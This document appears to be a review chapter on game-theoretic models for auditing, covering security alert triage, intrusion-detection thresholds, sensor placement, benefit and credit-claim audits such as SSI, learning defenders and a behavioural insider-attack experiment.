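The model that Yan and colleagues applied to Vanderbilt's medical records allows for many possible attackers and for alert counts that vary from day to day. But it treats the audit staff as a single budget, so it can't represent an analyst who handles only network alerts.

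The criticism applies beyond these two models. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 publications and found that most of the models leave out uncertainty about who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Models for tuning intrusion detection typically find the best settings for one fixed set of parameters and include no procedure for recalculating those settings as conditions change. As far as the reviewers know, security teams hardly use these models.

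### Policies that react to the queue

An attacker may also notice when the team is busy. In the example with varying counts, if A always splits two and two, an attacker who can tell busy shifts from quiet ones gains 0.47 from a network attack on a busy shift and 0.2 from malware on a quiet one, for an average of 0.33. The team can respond by looking at the queue before dividing A's time. A then clears an average of 2.5 network alerts on busy shifts and one on quiet shifts. The attacker's gain falls to 0.4 on busy shifts, and the attacker no longer gains from attacking on quiet shifts, so the average gain falls to 0.2.

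Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, built policies like this for a much larger problem. In each half-hour period, harmless activity raises a random number of alerts of each type. The attacker sees the whole queue and knows the team's policy and which alerts the team checked earlier, but not the random choice the team will make this time. The team sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. An attack succeeds if the team checks none of the alerts that the attack raised.

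The attacker has a budget and can launch several attacks in one period. Several attackers count as one attacker with their combined budget. This is a cautious assumption, because attackers who don't coordinate can't do more harm than attackers who do.

There are far too many possible queues to list a decision for each, so a neural network takes the alert counts and returns the share of the team's time to spend on each type. The method for training it, adversarial reinforcement learning, builds up a set of policies for each side:

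1. Both sides start with a simple policy, such as dividing their budget equally.
2. A linear program finds the best random mixture for each side, using only the policies found so far.
3. Each side trains a new network by trial and error to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. The new policies join the set, and the process repeats until neither side gains noticeably from a new one.

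In the tests this took fewer than 15 rounds. The result is approximate, because a trained network may not be the best possible response.

For the main test, they ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic from ten office desktops and five attacking laptops. They multiplied the harmless alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network, which gave about 92,000 alerts per half hour. Attacks that raise many alerts are fairly easy to catch. A botnet attack, which takes over computers to control them remotely, raises 106 "miscellaneous activity" alerts among about 7,300 harmless ones of the same type. Checking 100 alerts of that type at random catches the attack about 77 per cent of the time. A web application attack raises only 6 alerts, all of one type, among about 1,600 harmless ones, and 100 random checks of that type catch it about 32 per cent of the time.

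The learned policy did 50 per cent better than dividing the team's time equally among alert types. Equal division did much better than following Suricata's own priority ranking, but Schlenker and colleagues found that a priority list beat random assignment, so neither simple rule is a safe fallback. If the team misjudged the attacker's budget, the learned policy's results worsened by only about 5 per cent.

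Tong and colleagues also tested their approach on credit card fraud, a problem small enough for them to include the earlier methods that put alert types in random order, with and without caps. The learned policy usually beat all the alternatives by at least 25 per cent. The method with caps did up to 13 per cent better against a naive attacker who went for the most valuable frauds, but an attacker who planned more carefully could make its results nearly 18 per cent worse.

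These figures probably understate the team's losses. The simulated attacker is also a trained network, so a better attack may exist. The researchers left out one of the eight kinds of intrusion because it raised no alerts, and no policy for checking alerts can catch it.

Recent work on alert triage focuses less on attackers who adapt. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research from 2015 to 2026 and list robustness against adversaries as one of the persistent gaps. Only a few of their 87 core studies include evidence from working security centres. *Learning to Defer with Human Feedback*, a 2025 preprint in their survey, uses a type of method in which software decides which cases to hand to a person.

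*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares three triage methods under a limit on analysts' workload. It reports a benign-escalation fraction, which measures how much harmless material each method passes on to analysts. At the main setting, this was 0.000 for a reinforcement learning policy, 0.007 for a neural network trained on past harmless alerts and 0.041 for a statistical method that looks for unusual alerts. Because the study treats triage as a constrained decision problem rather than a game, its scores measure how well each method saves analysts' time, but not whether an attacker who learned the policy could evade it.

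### Detection thresholds as commitments

The team can also change how many alerts arrive. A detector typically scores activity by how suspicious it looks and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms.

When analysts are scarce, a less sensitive detector can work better. In the example with ten network and five malware alerts, and with B's skill back to normal, suppose a higher threshold cuts network alerts to five but misses a fifth of network attacks. A then clears an average of 1.33 network and 2.67 malware alerts, and the team catches 53 per cent of each kind of attack. The attacker's expected gain falls from 0.2 to below zero.

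Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied thresholds in 2016 as the team's commitment. The team sets one for each of its systems, and the attacker, who knows the settings, chooses which systems to attack together. The team's loss is

damage × (chance that every detector on the attacked systems stays silent) + cost of false alarms.

An attacker who targets more systems can do more damage but gives the team more chances to detect the attack. In the paper's small example with three systems, an undetected attack does damage of 3 on system X alone, 5 on Y alone, 6 on Z alone, and 7 on any two or all three.

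Suppose every detector misses half of all attacks. The attacker's best choice is Z, with an expected gain of 3, compared with 2.5 for Y, 1.5 for X and 1.75 for any pair. The team can make some detectors less sensitive without raising the attacker's best expected gain. If the detector on Y misses 60 per cent of attacks and the one on X misses 71 per cent, the attacker can still expect at most 3, whether from Z, from Y or from X and Y together, and the team has fewer false alarms to investigate. Laszka and colleagues prove that under the best thresholds, every system belongs to at least one of the attacker's best options. The attack set in the three-record example follows from the same reasoning.

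They also prove that finding the best set of systems to attack is NP-hard, so their larger test uses a simple attacker who adds one system at a time. The test covers 18 pressure sensors in a water network, and the detectors' error rates come from recordings of normal and malicious computer activity. Giving all the detectors the same threshold raised the loss by at least 18 per cent compared with setting each one separately. In trials with up to ten sensors, the simple attacker usually found the best attack, but in the worst case it got only 75 per cent of the best payoff. The true losses may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

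A team can also vary a threshold by time of day. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues studied a water system in which an attack does more damage when demand is high, in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016). The attacker knows the thresholds for the whole day and picks the hour to start. With the best fixed threshold, the total loss was 181.86, of which 99 was damage from the attack. With a threshold that changed during the day, the total loss was 138.88, of which 39 was damage. The varying threshold increased losses from false alarms and reconfiguration by about 17, but it made the detector sensitive at the hours when an attack would do the most damage.

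The advantage shrinks as the cost of changing the threshold rises. Each change cost 10 in this example, but at 45 or more, the best plan was never to change the threshold. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019) later extended the method to systems that also have random faults.

These models assign a fixed cost to each false alarm. This assumption suits an organisation that can pay for extra hours, but a team with a fixed number of analysts has to leave other alerts unchecked when it investigates a false alarm.

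### When the attacker can see the sensors

As with the random order of alert types in the Vanderbilt model, a random assignment helps only if the attacker doesn't see the result. When B was less skilled, A chose at random between two splits, which limited the attacker's gain to 0.33. An attacker who can see which split A is using gains 0.4 on the two-and-two shifts and 0.6 on the others, or 0.47 on average. The team would then do better to use the two-and-two split every time.

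Researchers disagree about how much an intruder can see. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) criticises a standard model in which the attacker has no insight into the defence for partly ignoring how advanced attackers operate. Such attackers study a network before they move through it.

In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place sensors along the links of a network, within limits on cost, computing capacity and the overall chance of a false alarm. An attacker then chooses routes to one or more targets. They compare an attacker who sees exactly where the sensors are with one who knows only the probabilities of the possible layouts.

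In their simplest example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the team has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack on either target gains the attacker 3 and loses the team 1, while a detected attack loses the attacker 1 and gains the team 1. If the attacker can see the sensor, they take the other route and gain 3, and the team loses 1. If the team places the sensor on either route with equal probability and hides its location, the attacker expects to gain 1 on each route and attacks both. One attack succeeds and the other fails, so the team breaks even.

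Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's calculation harder. Lin and colleagues show that an attacker who can see the layout can find the best route with a shortest-path algorithm, as a navigation program does. When the layout is hidden, finding the best response is NP-hard because the sensors' positions may be correlated.

Suppose a route passes two forks, each with a left and a right branch. Half the time the team puts perfect sensors on both left branches, and the other half on both right branches. A route that stays on one side succeeds half the time, and one that switches sides always fails. Each branch has a sensor half the time, so an attacker who treated the forks as independent would wrongly expect every route to succeed a quarter of the time.

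The team's own problem is NP-hard in both settings, so Lin and colleagues use search methods without a general guarantee. For visible layouts, they ran 3,500 tests small enough to compute the true optimum. Their search found it in 47 per cent of the tests. On average, its payoff fell short by 3.6 per cent of the possible range, compared with 43 per cent for a simpler method that added the most useful sensor at each step. In the worst case, their search fell short by 48 per cent.

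For hidden layouts, the search came within about 0.4 per cent of the full solution on average. All of these comparisons use networks with at most eight junctions. On larger networks, Lin and colleagues could check a plan only against the alternatives that their search had generated, so they could have missed a much better layout or attack.

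## Auditing benefit and credit claims when many people may misreport

Every applicant for benefits reports facts that only the applicant knows, and many ordinary people could gain by misreporting them. A benefits agency therefore can't treat its task as finding a few attackers among thousands of harmless cases, as an intrusion team does with alerts. The US Supplemental Security Income programme (SSI) supports older people and people with disabilities who have little money. It made payments to about 7.4 million people in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Security Income (SSI)* (2026). Under the rules in the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Resources* (2026), an individual may own no more than $2,000 in countable assets and a couple no more than $3,000. A home and one vehicle usually don't count, but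 cash and bank balances do.

A benefits agency can't afford to verify every claim, so it has to choose which ones to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* models this choice as a game between the agency and a population of claimants, rather than a single attacker. The agency announces an audit rate for each possible claim, and the claimants then decide what to claim. A lender that relies on applicants to state their own income has the same problem.

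Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm whose profit is visible only to its owner unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the repayment to an investor can't depend on the profit, because the owner would always report whatever led to the smallest repayment. The best contract then resembles an ordinary bond, in which the firm repays a fixed sum and is audited only when profits are low and it defaults. But Townsend also shows that auditing low reports at random can work better than auditing all of them, since the chance of an audit may be enough to keep an owner with high profits honest.

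### Who lies and who tells the truth

In the model, each person has a private type, which determines the payment they are entitled to. An honest claimant keeps that payment and loses nothing if audited. A false claim is worth

payment − audit rate × penalty.

The penalty depends on what a person claimed, not on their true circumstances, so a given false claim is worth the same to everyone who might make it. Let *u* be the value of the most profitable false claim. People entitled to less than *u*, called the "low types", all make a false claim worth *u*, and people entitled to more tell the truth. Under SSI, the liars would include people who own too much to qualify.

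Suppose there are three possible payments, 1, 2 and 3, with penalties of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 for falsely claiming them. If the agency audits 20 per cent of claims for 2 and 30 per cent of claims for 3, a false claim for 2 is worth 1.3 on average and a false claim for 3 is worth 1.65. People entitled to 1 therefore claim 3, and everybody else is honest. To stop the lying, the agency has to bring both values down to 1 by auditing about 29 per cent of claims for 2 and 44 per cent of claims for 3.

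The required rate is (payment − *u*) / penalty, the same formula the hospital used to hold an employee to a given gain. The difference is that honest claimants now receive a payment. If the lowest honest payment rose from 1 to 1.5, the required rates would fall to about 14 and 33 per cent.

### The best audit rate is out of reach

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives an example with two types of agents in equal numbers. Low types are entitled to a payment of 1 and high types to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the high payment is 4, and an audit costs the agency 1. The penalty for falsely claiming the low payment is 3, but no one wants to do that. Before payments and audits, the agency gains 3 from an honest low type, 4 from an honest high type and nothing from an agent who lies.

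A false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* if the agency audits a share *p* of high claims. Honesty is worth 1 to a low type, so lying stops paying at *p* = 0.25. If everyone is honest, the agency's average payoff per person is

½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 2 − *p*) = 2 − *p*/2.

If the low types lie, the agency pays them 2 each, spends *p* auditing them and collects 4*p* in penalties, so its average payoff is

½ × (−2 + 3*p*) + ½ × (2 − *p*) = *p*.

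| Share of high claims audited | Low types | Agency's payoff per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lie | 0 |
| 0.20 | lie | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | indifferent | 0.25 to 1.875 |
| 0.26 | tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 0.30 | tell the truth | 1.85 |
| 1 | tell the truth | 1.50 |

The model uses pessimistic tie-breaking, which assumes that people settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. At a rate of exactly 0.25, all the low types therefore lie and the agency gets 0.25. Just above that rate, it gets almost 1.875. The agency can improve on any rate above 0.25 by choosing a slightly lower one that is still above 0.25, so no rate is best. Townsend noticed a similar problem in his model. If a caught owner's loss can be arbitrarily severe, the audit probability can shrink toward zero, but at zero nothing deters lying.

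An agency loses little if it audits slightly too often. At an audit rate of 0.26 it loses 0.005 per person compared with the unreachable optimum, while at 0.24 it loses about 1.6. The loss jumps because all the low types in the example fear the penalty equally, so half the population starts misreporting at once. Real claimants differ in how much they fear being caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm whose applicants lose different amounts when caught. A single audit rate deters those with the most to lose, and the firm often does best to tolerate some cheating by the rest.

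### Finding good rates for many claims

With more types, the agency can describe any outcome worth aiming for by choosing the lowest type that tells the truth and the one false claim that everyone below that type makes. It leaves smaller claims unaudited, audits the chosen claim just enough to make it worth *u*, and audits the remaining claims slightly more so that nobody prefers them.

That leaves only *u* to set. It must lie between two neighbouring honest payments, and the agency's payoff changes linearly with *u*, so the best value is just inside one end of that gap. Each pair of choices therefore gives two sets of audit rates to test. With 100 types there are about 10,000 sets, and a computer can use running totals to score each in one step. The best-scoring set can come as close to the highest achievable payoff as the agency likes.

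An agency can sometimes do better by tolerating false claims than by deterring them. In the two-type example, suppose low types make up a share *q* of the population instead of half. Deterring them from lying gives the agency almost 1.75 + 0.25*q* per person, while auditing nobody and paying the false claims gives it 2 − 4*q*. The second figure is larger if *q* is below 1/17, or about 6 per cent, because nearly all the audits needed for deterrence would then go to high types who report truthfully.

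An agency that also counts the claimants' payoffs should be a little more lenient. Payments and penalties cancel out because they only move money between the two sides, and the break-even share rises to one in 13. Similarly, in the three-type simulations in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the policy that maximises the agency's own payoff enforces honesty over a wider range of populations than the policy that maximises the combined payoff.

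These calculations require the agency to know the mix of types. If it doesn't, and the mix changes from one period to the next, it can learn which audit rates work well by trial. The candidate audit rates don't depend on the mix, so the agency can keep a score for each candidate, pick among them at random with a bias toward high scores, and update the scores after each period. Its total shortfall against the best fixed rates in hindsight grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of periods, so the average shortfall per period shrinks toward zero.

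The agency still has to know the payments, the penalties and its own payoff in each period. The payoff is the hardest to observe because it includes the harm from unaudited false claims. Learning is also slower if the agency doesn't know how much people gain from a lie. For that problem, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the shortfall can grow as the two-thirds power of the number of periods. Over a million periods, the shortfall would be roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving aside constant factors.

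Larger penalties can only help the agency in this model, because raising them does not directly reduce its payoff, unlike raising fines in the hospital audit game. If the agency doubles the penalty for a false high claim from 4 to 8, it can halve the audit rate to 12.5 per cent. Liars expect the same loss, so nobody's behaviour changes, and the agency's payoff approaches 1.94 instead of 1.875. Someone who qualifies for SSI has few assets to pay a fine from, though, so a large penalty would probably have to take another form, such as losing future benefits.

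### Should audit rates respond to the claims?

An agency could also set its audit rates after the claims arrive. If it expects half of them to be high and 80 per cent are, many people must be lying, and it could audit more.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that letting audit rates respond to the claims received doesn't raise the payoff an agency can approach when it pays for each audit, under two assumptions. The population must be large enough that one person's claim doesn't noticeably change the totals, and penalties must not grow proportionally faster than payments. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fine meets the second condition. Claimants care only about the audit rates they end up facing, so any stable pattern of claims under a responsive rule would also be stable if the agency had announced those rates as fixed. A responsive rule can rule out the bad patterns,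 but so can a fixed rate slightly above the threshold.

In the two-type example, the agency could announce that it will audit 25 per cent of high claims if exactly half of all claims are high, and every claim otherwise. Lying then can't become established, and the agency gets the full 1.875, which is 0.005 more than with a fixed rate of 26 per cent. But it has to know exactly how many people are entitled to the high payment and be willing to audit the whole population if a few more eligible people apply than expected.

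When the number of auditors is fixed, the audit rate falls as claims rise. Suppose the agency can do one audit for every five people. If everyone is honest, half the population claims the high payment, and the agency can audit 40 per cent of those claims, which is more than enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the high payment, it can audit only 20 per cent, and lying pays. Lying becomes worthwhile once more than 60 per cent of the people entitled only to the low payment lie, because the audit rate then drops below 25 per cent.

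No audit rule within that budget removes the outcome where everyone lies. To remove it, the agency needs the capacity for more than one audit per four people, although it has to carry out only half that many once people are honest.

Responding to an individual's own record is different from responding to the totals. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study companies that run AI models for paying customers and may secretly substitute a cheaper model. Each provider puts down a deposit and loses a fraction of it if a random check catches a substitution. Suppose cheating saves 1 per query, the deposit is 20, one query in ten is checked, and a caught provider loses half its deposit. The expected penalty is 1 per query, just enough to deter cheating. After one catch, the deposit is 10 and the expected penalty falls to 0.5, which is less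 than the 1 that cheating still saves.

Shang and colleagues give each provider a suspicion score, based on signs such as odd outputs or disagreement with other providers, and audit those with higher scores more often. They also increase the penalties for providers with a bad record and keep deposits at risk for a while after a provider asks to withdraw. In a deliberately difficult simulation, the three measures together cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 per cent compared with a system without memory. A uniform audit rate needed 1.1 to 2.5 times as many audits to achieve the same security, and in one setting no uniform rate was high enough. However, the audits may not account for most of the improvement, since the harsher penalties were the most effective of the three measures when used alone.

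The theoretical part is less convincing. Shang and colleagues calculate that, with a deposit of 0.30 times the fee per query, responsive audits reduce the necessary baseline audit rate from 37 to 14.5 per cent. But in that example, a caught provider loses at most half the deposit, or 0.15 times the fee, while cheating once saves 0.25 times the fee. Cheating is therefore profitable even if every query is checked, so neither audit rate can deter it. The paper's guarantee also covers only providers who cheat at a steady rate.

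Benefit agencies deal with the same people month after month, so they too could use individual histories. But an honest claimant with unusual finances would look suspicious every month.

### Using the records an agency already has

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules for people who change what they report to score better. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers agencies, such as homelessness services, that score applicants using both agency records and self-reports. Without audits, an agency that uses a fixed scoring rule can keep applicants honest only by ignoring the self-reports, however useful they are.

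Estornell and colleagues look for the policy that minimises the gain from lying when everyone else is honest and the number of audits is limited. If everyone above a certain score gets the same benefit, then under the best policy the agency never audits a report that its records prove true, always audits one that they prove false, and audits with equal probability every other report whose applicant could have gained from lying. Any lie that gets an applicant above that score is worth the same, so unequal audit rates would make some lies more attractive than others.

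Suppose 100 applicants score high enough to qualify for a benefit worth 1, and the agency's records already confirm 40 of them. The agency can do 15 audits, and a caught liar loses the benefit and pays a fine of 3. If the agency spreads the audits evenly over all 100 applicants, it catches a liar 15 per cent of the time, and the expected gain from lying is 1 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.4. Auditing only the 60 unconfirmed applicants raises the chance of catching a liar to 25 per cent, which reduces the expected gain to zero.

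*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* also derives equal audit rates when every successful claim pays the same amount. When payments differ, larger claims need higher rates, as in the three-payment example.

If the agency has a fixed number of places, such as 20 flats, and gives them to the highest scorers, equal audit rates are only approximately optimal. An applicant's chance of getting a flat then depends on everyone else's score, and a caught liar's flat goes to the next person on the list. Estornell and colleagues prove that auditing all the winners at the same rate is still within a known bound of the best policy. With 20 flats, four audits and the same fine, lying is worth at most 0.2 more than under the best policy.

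Checking whether a policy makes everyone honest can be much harder. In general, even with two applicants, it requires counting the solutions of a problem for which no fast method is known. But for common scoring formulas and well-behaved populations, the check can be done quickly.

Audits may also lead people to qualify honestly. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their income at a cost of 0.3 or inflate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs 2. If the lender audits 5 per cent of income and asset claims, inflating assets has an expected cost of 0.3, the lowest of the three options. At 40 per cent, that rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

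Applicants in this model can differ in which facts they can fake. If each of them can fake several, dividing a fixed number of audits among the facts is NP-hard, because checking income does not deter someone who can fake assets instead.

### What audits cost honest claimants

Once an audit policy deters all lying, every audit falls on an honest person. In the two-type example, the agency audits slightly more than a quarter of the people who rightly claim the high payment. The model counts only the agency's costs, although claimants also have to find documents and may wait longer for their money. Suppose each audit also lowers the claimant's payoff by 1, whether or not they lied. This burden itself discourages lying, so the required audit rate drops to 20 per cent. But when everyone's payoffs are counted, enforcing honesty is worthwhile only if low types make up more than about 12 per cent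 of the population, up from 8 per cent.

The model also assumes that an audit never finds an honest person guilty. Such mistakes can easily happen under SSI's rules. A federal tax refund, for example, doesn't count toward the asset limit for 12 months. Someone with $2,500 in the bank, $1,000 of it from a refund ten months ago, is under the limit today but could be over it in a few months without saving any more. An auditor who looked only at the balance would wrongly conclude that this person is over the limit today, and the claimant could easily make the same mistake in good faith. Justice in Aging's *The SSI Resource Limit and Common Solutions* notes that the rules on the limit date from 1989 and make it hard for recipients to save for emergencies or a rental deposit, so many honest people probably have assets close to the limit.

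Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include wrongful accusations in their model. Suppose half of all applicants qualify, approval is worth 1, faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2, and being caught leaves an applicant 5 worse off than being approved. Audits wrongly flag one in four of the honest applicants they check. Faking stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of 0.8/5 = 16 per cent, where the firm decides 98 per cent of cases correctly. Auditing more deters nobody else and wrongly accuses more honest applicants, so accuracy falls to 90 per cent at an audit rate of 80 per cent. Beyond that rate, honest applicants expect to lose by applying and stay away, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

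Larger penalties can also do harm when people are wrongly accused. Among the combinations of audit rate and penalty that deter equally well, a firm that doesn't bear the harm to the people it wrongly accuses prefers rare audits and the harshest penalty allowed. If that harm is included and grows faster than the penalty, the best policy is a moderate penalty with more frequent audits. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, where the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by cheating. When a benefit becomes more valuable, the agency should therefore audit more claims and leave the penalty unchanged.

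## Attackers who are unknown, imperfectly rational or poorly informed

Most of the models so far assume that the auditor knows the attacker's payoffs, that the attacker always picks the most profitable option, and that the attacker knows the audit probabilities. The first assumption is reasonable for a benefits agency, which knows what each false claim would pay. But a hospital can only guess what a nurse gains from reading a former spouse's record, and a security team may not even know who its attackers are.

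Collins and colleagues trace part of the problem to a change in how people use equilibria. In classical game theory, an equilibrium predicts where the players will end up, and no player has to calculate it. A security team has to calculate the equilibrium in advance and then follow it, so the team needs to know every attacker's options and payoffs. About three quarters of the models they reviewed have only two players, and none of the papers fully states what each player has to know.

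Collins and colleagues' review leaves out privacy applications such as hospital auditing, where the auditor has somewhat better information because the hospital has a list of its staff and sets the penalties itself. But they also recommend taking a model's numbers from existing standards, such as severity scores for software vulnerabilities, and nobody publishes comparable scores for how tempting a patient's record is.

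A model can allow for several possible attackers. In *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, the defender assigns a probability to each type of attacker, for example naive, intermediate or advanced, before deciding how many decoys to set up. This requires the defender to estimate those probabilities as well as each type's payoffs.

### Minimising regret

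An auditor who can't estimate the attacker's payoffs can still judge a policy by its results. The auditor's regret is the average payoff that the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the average payoff the auditor actually earned. A regret-minimising method shrinks this gap toward zero over many rounds, whatever the attacker does. In 2011 Blocki and colleagues designed one for hospitals, called the Regret Minimizing Audit mechanism, that needs no information about what employees want.

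The weakness is that standard regret holds the attacker's past actions fixed. It measures how well another strategy would have done against those same actions and ignores that the attacker would have acted differently. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, show the effect with a police chief who enforces the speed limit in a tourist resort:

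| | Drivers speed | Drivers keep to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy inspection** | police 0.19, drivers 0 | police 0.7, drivers 0.8 |
| **Light inspection** | police 0.2, drivers 1 | police 1, drivers 0.8 |

Light inspection gives the police a higher payoff whatever drivers do on a given day. A method that minimises standard regret therefore ends up inspecting lightly every day, and drivers speed. The police get 0.2 a day and have no regret, because they would have earned only 0.19 by inspecting the same speeding drivers heavily.

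If the police instead commit to heavy inspection on one day in five, chosen at random, speeding is worth 0.8 to drivers on average, the same as keeping to the limit. If drivers then keep to the limit, the police get 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94 on average.

The police have to know the drivers' payoffs to find that rate, and tourists have to know the rate. Blocki and colleagues therefore propose a measure called *k*-adaptive regret, which compares strategies against an attacker who would have reacted to what happened in the last few rounds. Suppose each tourist stays for a week and speeds from the second day unless they have already seen heavy inspection. The police then do best by inspecting heavily on the tourist's first day. Their average payoff is 0.96 a day if the tourist drives cautiously that day and 0.88 if the tourist speeds.

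A method that minimises this kind of regret would eventually find the plan of inspecting only on the first day, without knowing the tourists' payoffs. Blocki and colleagues suggest that the same model suits temporary hospital staff, so a hospital might audit new arrivals early and make sure they notice. The plan works because newcomers don't know it, and someone who did would speed for the other six days.

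Learning the plan could take far too long. Their proven limit on average regret is

(*m* + 4√(*N* log *N*)) / *T*^¼,

where *m* is the number of past rounds that matter, *N* the number of strategies compared and *T* the number of rounds. With a week of memory and only two strategies, the limit falls below 0.1 after more than a hundred million days. Actual learning may be much faster than this worst case, but they also prove that no efficient method can compare all the fixed strategies, under a standard assumption in computer science. If the attacker remembers the whole history of the game, no method can guarantee low regret.

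### Learning what the attacker wants

If the attacker's payoffs are stable, the auditor can infer them from the attacker's choices. In Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia's *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), the defender tries a series of commitments and observes which target the attacker picks each time.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B and nothing from a guarded target. The defender loses 1 from an attack on an unguarded target and doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. If the defender guards each target half the time, the attacker chooses A. If it guards A more than 75 per cent of the time, the attacker switches to B. The defender can find this switching point to within 0.1 percentage points in ten tries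 by halving the remaining range each time. At that point the attacker is indifferent between the targets, and if it chooses A, the defender loses only 0.25 on average.

With more targets, the number of tries depends on how many of the possible schedules would make the attacker choose each target, according to *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022). A target that the attacker would choose only under a narrow range of schedules is hard to find.

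Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) allowed a different type of attacker to arrive in each round, rather than assuming a single attacker. The defender's regret against the best single commitment in hindsight shrinks toward zero. Unlike the police chief's standard regret, this measure accounts for how each attacker would have responded to that commitment.

Hospitals would find these methods hard to use. An airport would notice an attack on an unguarded terminal, but a hospital learns only of violations that it audits or that somebody reports. Each violation it observes also means that a patient has lost some privacy.

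The attacker can also mislead a defender who learns this way. In the three-record example, suppose the hospital infers the employee's gains from their choices, and the employee behaves as though the former spouse's record, B, were worth 30 instead of 6. The hospital moves all of its half audit to B, which lowers B's apparent value to 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, the same as the value of the celebrity's record, A, which now has no audits. The employee opens A and gains 10 instead of 3.33, and the hospital's payoff falls from −9 to −12. The hospital has no reason to suspect deception, because an employee who really had those payoffs could make the same choice.

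Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker able to imitate any payoffs can do no better than to make the defender play its maximin strategy, the schedule that would be best if the attacker always chose the most harmful target. The defender could have calculated this schedule without learning about the attacker. In the example, it puts the whole half audit on B.

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a rule for using what it learns. Suppose the hospital always audits B with a probability 0.01 lower than its calculation suggests. An employee who keeps up the pretence then has to open B, which is really worth 6 − 0.49 × 16 = −1.84 to them, so they no longer gain from this bluff. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for computing the best rule of this kind, and in randomly generated games it did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation.

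They leave out what the attacker loses by pretending while the defender is still learning. The employee would have to keep opening B even when the hospital audited it 40 per cent of the time, and would probably lose their job before benefiting from the trick. The threat is more realistic from intruders on a computer network, who can try again after the team catches them.

An auditor can avoid manipulation altogether by planning for a range of possible payoffs instead of learning from the attacker, but this requires more audits. In the three-record example, if each of the employee's gains could be 2 higher than the hospital thinks, full deterrence takes 1.28 audits per period instead of 1.04.

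### What people did in an insider-attack game

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond to the warnings that Xu and colleagues designed for rational attackers. They recruited people online to play employees who steal data from their company's computers. On each turn, a player saw six computers, with the points to be won or lost on each and the probability that one of two security analysts was monitoring it. The player picked a computer, saw a message and then decided whether to attack or withdraw. The game had four rounds of 25 turns, with new computers in each round. Players received $1 plus 2 cents a point.

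The analysts monitored a third of the computers on average. One group always saw a warning when the chosen computer was monitored, and saw a false one about half the time when it wasn't. A second group also saw how often the warnings for that computer were false. A third group never saw warnings.

| Group | People | Turns on which they attacked | Prediction for a rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
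| No warnings | 96 | 98% | 100% |
| Warnings | 98 | 79% | 33% |
| Warnings, with the share of false ones shown | 96 | 81% | 33% |

Warnings reduced attacks, but by much less than predicted. Players attacked nearly three quarters of the time after a warning, although the model predicted they would always withdraw. Telling them how often warnings were false made no difference. Almost half the players attacked on more than 95 per cent of their turns.

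These players may have been acting rationally. After a warning, an attack was worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing, and the prediction of 33 per cent assumes that an indifferent attacker withdraws. The three groups also earned about the same number of points, which fits the theorem that optimal signalling doesn't change the attacker's expected gain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that indifferent attackers do what the defender prefers than against people's ability to calculate.

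Warnings on surname alerts raise the hospital's payoff from −350 to −160 if all warned employees withdraw, but only to about −303 if three quarters of them go ahead. With that many going ahead, warnings do more harm than good if each access that an honest user abandons lowers the hospital's payoff by more than about 2.2, compared with about 8.7 under full compliance.

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' persistence with a computer model of memory. A simulated player estimates the value of an attack by averaging remembered outcomes, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. An early version stored only the outcomes, and it attacked about half the time after a warning. The later version also stores what the player expected, so a player who expected to gain points but lost them remembers both the expectation and the loss. Its results closely match the behaviour of the group that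 received ordinary warnings.

The stakes in the game were small, whereas employees in the trial of emails to hospital staff could lose their jobs, and only 2 per cent of those emailed repeated the violation. A second experiment suggests that having something to lose matters even in the game. In *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues gave some players 100 points at the start. When players could see the monitoring probabilities, those given points attacked less in the first two rounds than those who started with nothing. The difference then disappeared, probably because the others had also earned points they could lose.

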